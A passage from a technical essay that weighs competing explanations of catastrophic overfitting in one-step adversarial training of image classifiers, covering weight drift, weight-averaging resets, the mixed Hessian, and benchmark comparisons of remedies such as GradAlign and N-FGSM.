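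Images closest to a decision boundary should usually fail first under any process that gradually makes a network more vulnerable, so this order does not favour the drift account in particular. But the order helps explain why abnormal examples and images with large gradients seemed to drive the collapse in earlier experiments. Both groups contain many images that the network classifies with low confidence, and these would fail early whatever the cause.

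Pan also found that over the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, the variance of the cosine between the attack directions increased by a factor of 150 to 280, and successive values became more strongly correlated. These are statistical warning signs often seen in systems near a tipping point, where the force that returns the system to its usual state is weakening. This suggests that a restoring force existed earlier in training and gradually disappeared, which differs somewhat from a plateau that never had one.

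### Early layers or late layers?

Pan found more of the drift in the late layers, but this does not necessarily contradict the shortcut account. Eight of the ten convolutional layers in the last two of the network's four stages accounted for 58% of the squared change in the weights, but those two stages contain about 94% of the convolutional weights in a standard ResNet-18. The 58% share therefore does not show that the late weights changed unusually much, and the early layers may well have changed more per weight.

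Pan also could not locate the damage in a few layers. He ranked the layers' weight arrays by how much they had changed and restored about the top fifth to their values before the collapse. PGD-10 accuracy rose from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below the original 40.9%. Restoring a random selection of the same size lowered it to 1.0%.

Changes in different layers can also depend on one another. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* found that features shared across classes disappear from the second-to-last layer after a collapse. This could happen because the early layers stop passing on the necessary information, even if the later weights change little.

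### Resetting the weights to their average

If the averaged weights are still robust when the current weights collapse, training can continue from the average. Pan built a guard that measures PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and replaces the current weights with the average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far. The guard waits at least three epochs between resets and allows at most five resets.

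He combined the guard with a new one-step method that penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the guard, and none collapsed with it. The guarded runs averaged 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 50.49% for multi-step PGD training with averaged weights.

However, the guard acted in only one of these four runs. The other seed that had collapsed without the guard survived with no reset. Pan notes that small changes to the program alter the sequence of random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse. Zero collapses in four runs is also statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

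The run in which the guard acted provides better evidence. With a threshold of 8 points, it ended at 50.61% AutoAttack accuracy. With a threshold of 10 points, training was identical until epoch 18, but the first reset came one epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and the run ended at 7.94%. A reset at epoch 18 without a detector gave 49.99%. Evidently, resetting to the averaged weights rescued the network if it happened in time.

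The guard did little to improve plain FGSM training. AutoAttack accuracy was 38.34%, about the same as the 37.28% that plain FGSM reaches in the FastAT benchmark, where the researchers choose the best averaged checkpoint. With no limit on resets, the guard triggered 68 resets in 100 epochs. Pan explains that the weights in plain FGSM training keep drifting in one direction and pull the average with them, so each reset returns to a less robust starting point. The penalties in his own method suppress this drift.

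### Does training reward the collapse?

A shortcut account suggests that the network collapses because collapsing helps reduce its training loss. Pan found almost no such benefit, but his result conflicts with that account less than it seems to, partly because of how he measured the benefit.

His paths start at the averaged weights, not at the current weights from just before the collapse. Averaging often improves a network, and in the FastAT benchmark it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of multi-step PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49%. Before the collapse, the current weights may therefore have had a higher loss than the averaged weights, and the collapse may have lowered their loss to about the average's level. The paths would then look flat even though the collapse had reduced the loss. Such a reduction is plausible because FGSM accuracy rises sharply in a collapse.

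The 7.5% variation may also be larger than it sounds. Training used label smoothing of 0.4, which usually sets the target probability at 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the others. With these targets, the loss is 1.44 for a perfect fit and 2.30 for guessing. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change at a loss of 1.9 is 0.14, about a sixth of that range.

Pan's explanation for the guard's failure also suggests that training rewards the drift to some extent, at least in plain FGSM training. Random noise has no preferred direction, so a persistent drift requires a systematic push. The timing also fits, since plain FGSM training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds. This is more regular than random wandering would suggest, though the shared learning-rate schedule could explain some of the regularity. Chance seems to matter more in Pan's own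 method, where only half of the unguarded runs collapsed.

Both accounts can be true if the shortcut lowers the training loss only as much as robustness does, which is all that the degenerate minimum described by Tramèr and colleagues requires. The weights could then drift towards the shortcut at first, and training could strengthen it once the one-step attack had begun to fail. The accounts conflict only if one claims that a strong reward starts the collapse and the other claims that training never pushes towards collapse.

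One could test this by measuring the loss of the current weights on the same images shortly before and after the collapse. Averaging the loss gradient over many batches would also show whether it has a consistent component in the direction of the later drift. Even a small component could be enough to cause the drift, because gradient descent takes hundreds of steps per epoch.

### The mixed Hessian

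Neither drift nor a shortcut immediately explains why the final change is so fast. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2026) attributes the sudden loss of robustness to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. A mixed Hessian contains second derivatives with respect to two different groups of variables. In adversarial training, the natural groups are the weights and the pixel values:

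$$M=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}.$$

Each entry measures how much the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel value changes when one weight changes. Input curvature measures how much that slope changes when the image changes and the weights stay fixed. Teymourian and colleagues, for example, use input curvature to estimate the best attack step.

Either the input curvature or the mixed derivative can be zero when the other is not. The function $\theta x$ is a straight line in $x$, so its input curvature is zero, but its mixed derivative is 1. The function $x^2+\theta$ has an input curvature of 2 and a mixed derivative of zero.

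Large weights can increase the mixed derivatives. If a score is $a\,b\,x$, with weights $a$ and $b$, its slope in $x$ is $ab$, and the mixed derivative with respect to $a$ and $x$ is $b$. Increasing $a$ by 0.1 raises the slope by 0.1 when both weights are 1, and by 1 when both are 10. The larger singular values that Lin and colleagues measured could therefore make the attack direction change faster during training.

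A first-order calculation shows how this could become unstable. Suppose that training uses one image, a learning rate $\eta$ and the perturbation $\delta=\varepsilon q$, where $g$ is the input gradient and $q=\text{sign}(g)$. The perturbation changes the weight gradient by about $M\delta$, so it adds $-\eta M\delta$ to the weight update. This in turn changes the input gradient by

$$-\eta\,M^\top M\,\delta .$$

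Before the update, the attack's predicted increase in loss from $\delta$ was $\varepsilon\,q^\top g$. This part of the update reduces that prediction by $\eta\varepsilon^2\|Mq\|^2$.

A moderate reduction is useful because it makes the loss less sensitive to the attack. But the reduction grows with the square of the mixed Hessian $M$, so tripling $M$ makes it nine times as large. If the reduction exceeds the original prediction, the update overshoots and the old perturbation appears to lower the loss. The calculation leaves out the other images and the rest of the update, so it illustrates a possible route to collapse but does not prove that real networks follow it.

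*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* bases its causal claim on an analysis of the training dynamics and introduces a penalty that stabilises them. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It prevents the collapse and makes one-step training at least as robust as multi-step training. It also improves multi-step training, which the paper presents as a sign that stabilising the mixed Hessian is useful more generally.

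That improvement is weaker evidence about the cause of the collapse, since penalties that make a network's outputs more consistent can increase robustness in several ways. They may reduce input curvature and weight size as well as the mixed Hessian. To isolate the mixed Hessian, an experiment would have to change its growth while keeping input curvature about the same. If the mixed Hessian is the cause, the collapse should depend on that growth.

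### Does a successful remedy confirm its explanation?

Nearly every explanation of catastrophic overfitting comes with a remedy, and the remedy's success often serves as evidence for the explanation. The FastAT benchmark by Pan and Yao compares many of these remedies in the same setting. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from the benchmark's released results, as Pan lists them.

| Method | Intended target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
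|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | none | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| Kim and colleagues' remedy | distorted boundaries | 38.33% | 18.83% | 11.94% |
| GradAlign | non-linearity | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| ELLE | non-linearity | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% |
| N-FGSM | too little noise | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | abnormal examples | 47.38% | 22.74% | 8.74% |
| LIET | label information | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
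| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | none | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

GradAlign, N-FGSM and N-FGSM with AAER have almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, although they are based on different explanations. ELLE is based on the same explanation as GradAlign and also encourages local linearity, but its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 15 points lower. ELLE's standard deviation over three runs is 25.27 points, which is what two successful runs at 47% and one failed run at 3% would give. A single failed run would be better evidence about the strength or reliability of the penalty than about whether non-linearity causes the collapse.

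The benchmark also hides many collapses, because it uses averaged weights and the best checkpoint from each run. This is still a fair way to compare what each method can achieve. Plain FGSM, for example, looks moderately robust in the table even though its current weights lose nearly all their robustness. A small advantage in the table may therefore mean that a method was more robust before it collapsed, benefited more from averaging, or did not collapse. The benchmark's results are not evidence for or against the shortcut account, because they do not include LAP.

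A remedy is better evidence about a supposed cause when a matched control isolates that cause. LAP's random-direction variant is such a control, and its success weakens the claim that the perturbation has to oppose a shortcut. Pan's reset at a fixed epoch is another, because it shows that the averaged weights made the run recover and the detector only determined when to reset.

At larger perturbation budgets, researchers disagree on which remedies work. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, GradAlign remained robust in the AAER experiments by Lin and colleagues and in the LAP experiments, but it collapsed in all three runs by Zhao and colleagues. The results for ZeroGrad are nearly reversed. The table gives accuracies at the end of training. The PGD attacks used 50 steps.

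| Method | AAER experiments, PGD | LAP experiments, AutoAttack | Backdoor experiments, PGD | Backdoor experiments, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 27.90% | 19.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ZeroGrad | 6.37% | 0.00% | 16.76% | 10.87% |

GradAlign also worked in the backdoor experiments before it collapsed, reaching 17.02% AutoAttack accuracy at its best checkpoint. The AAER and LAP experiments trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 30 epochs, with a learning rate that rose to 0.2 and then fell, while the backdoor experiments used an ordinary ResNet-18. The network, the training settings or the strength of GradAlign's penalty could explain the different results, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already seen collapses when the penalty was too weak.

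The failed runs would count against the curvature view only if gradient alignment stayed high while robustness disappeared. If alignment fell first, the penalty had failed to keep it high. Recording alignment every few batches in those three runs would distinguish the two cases.
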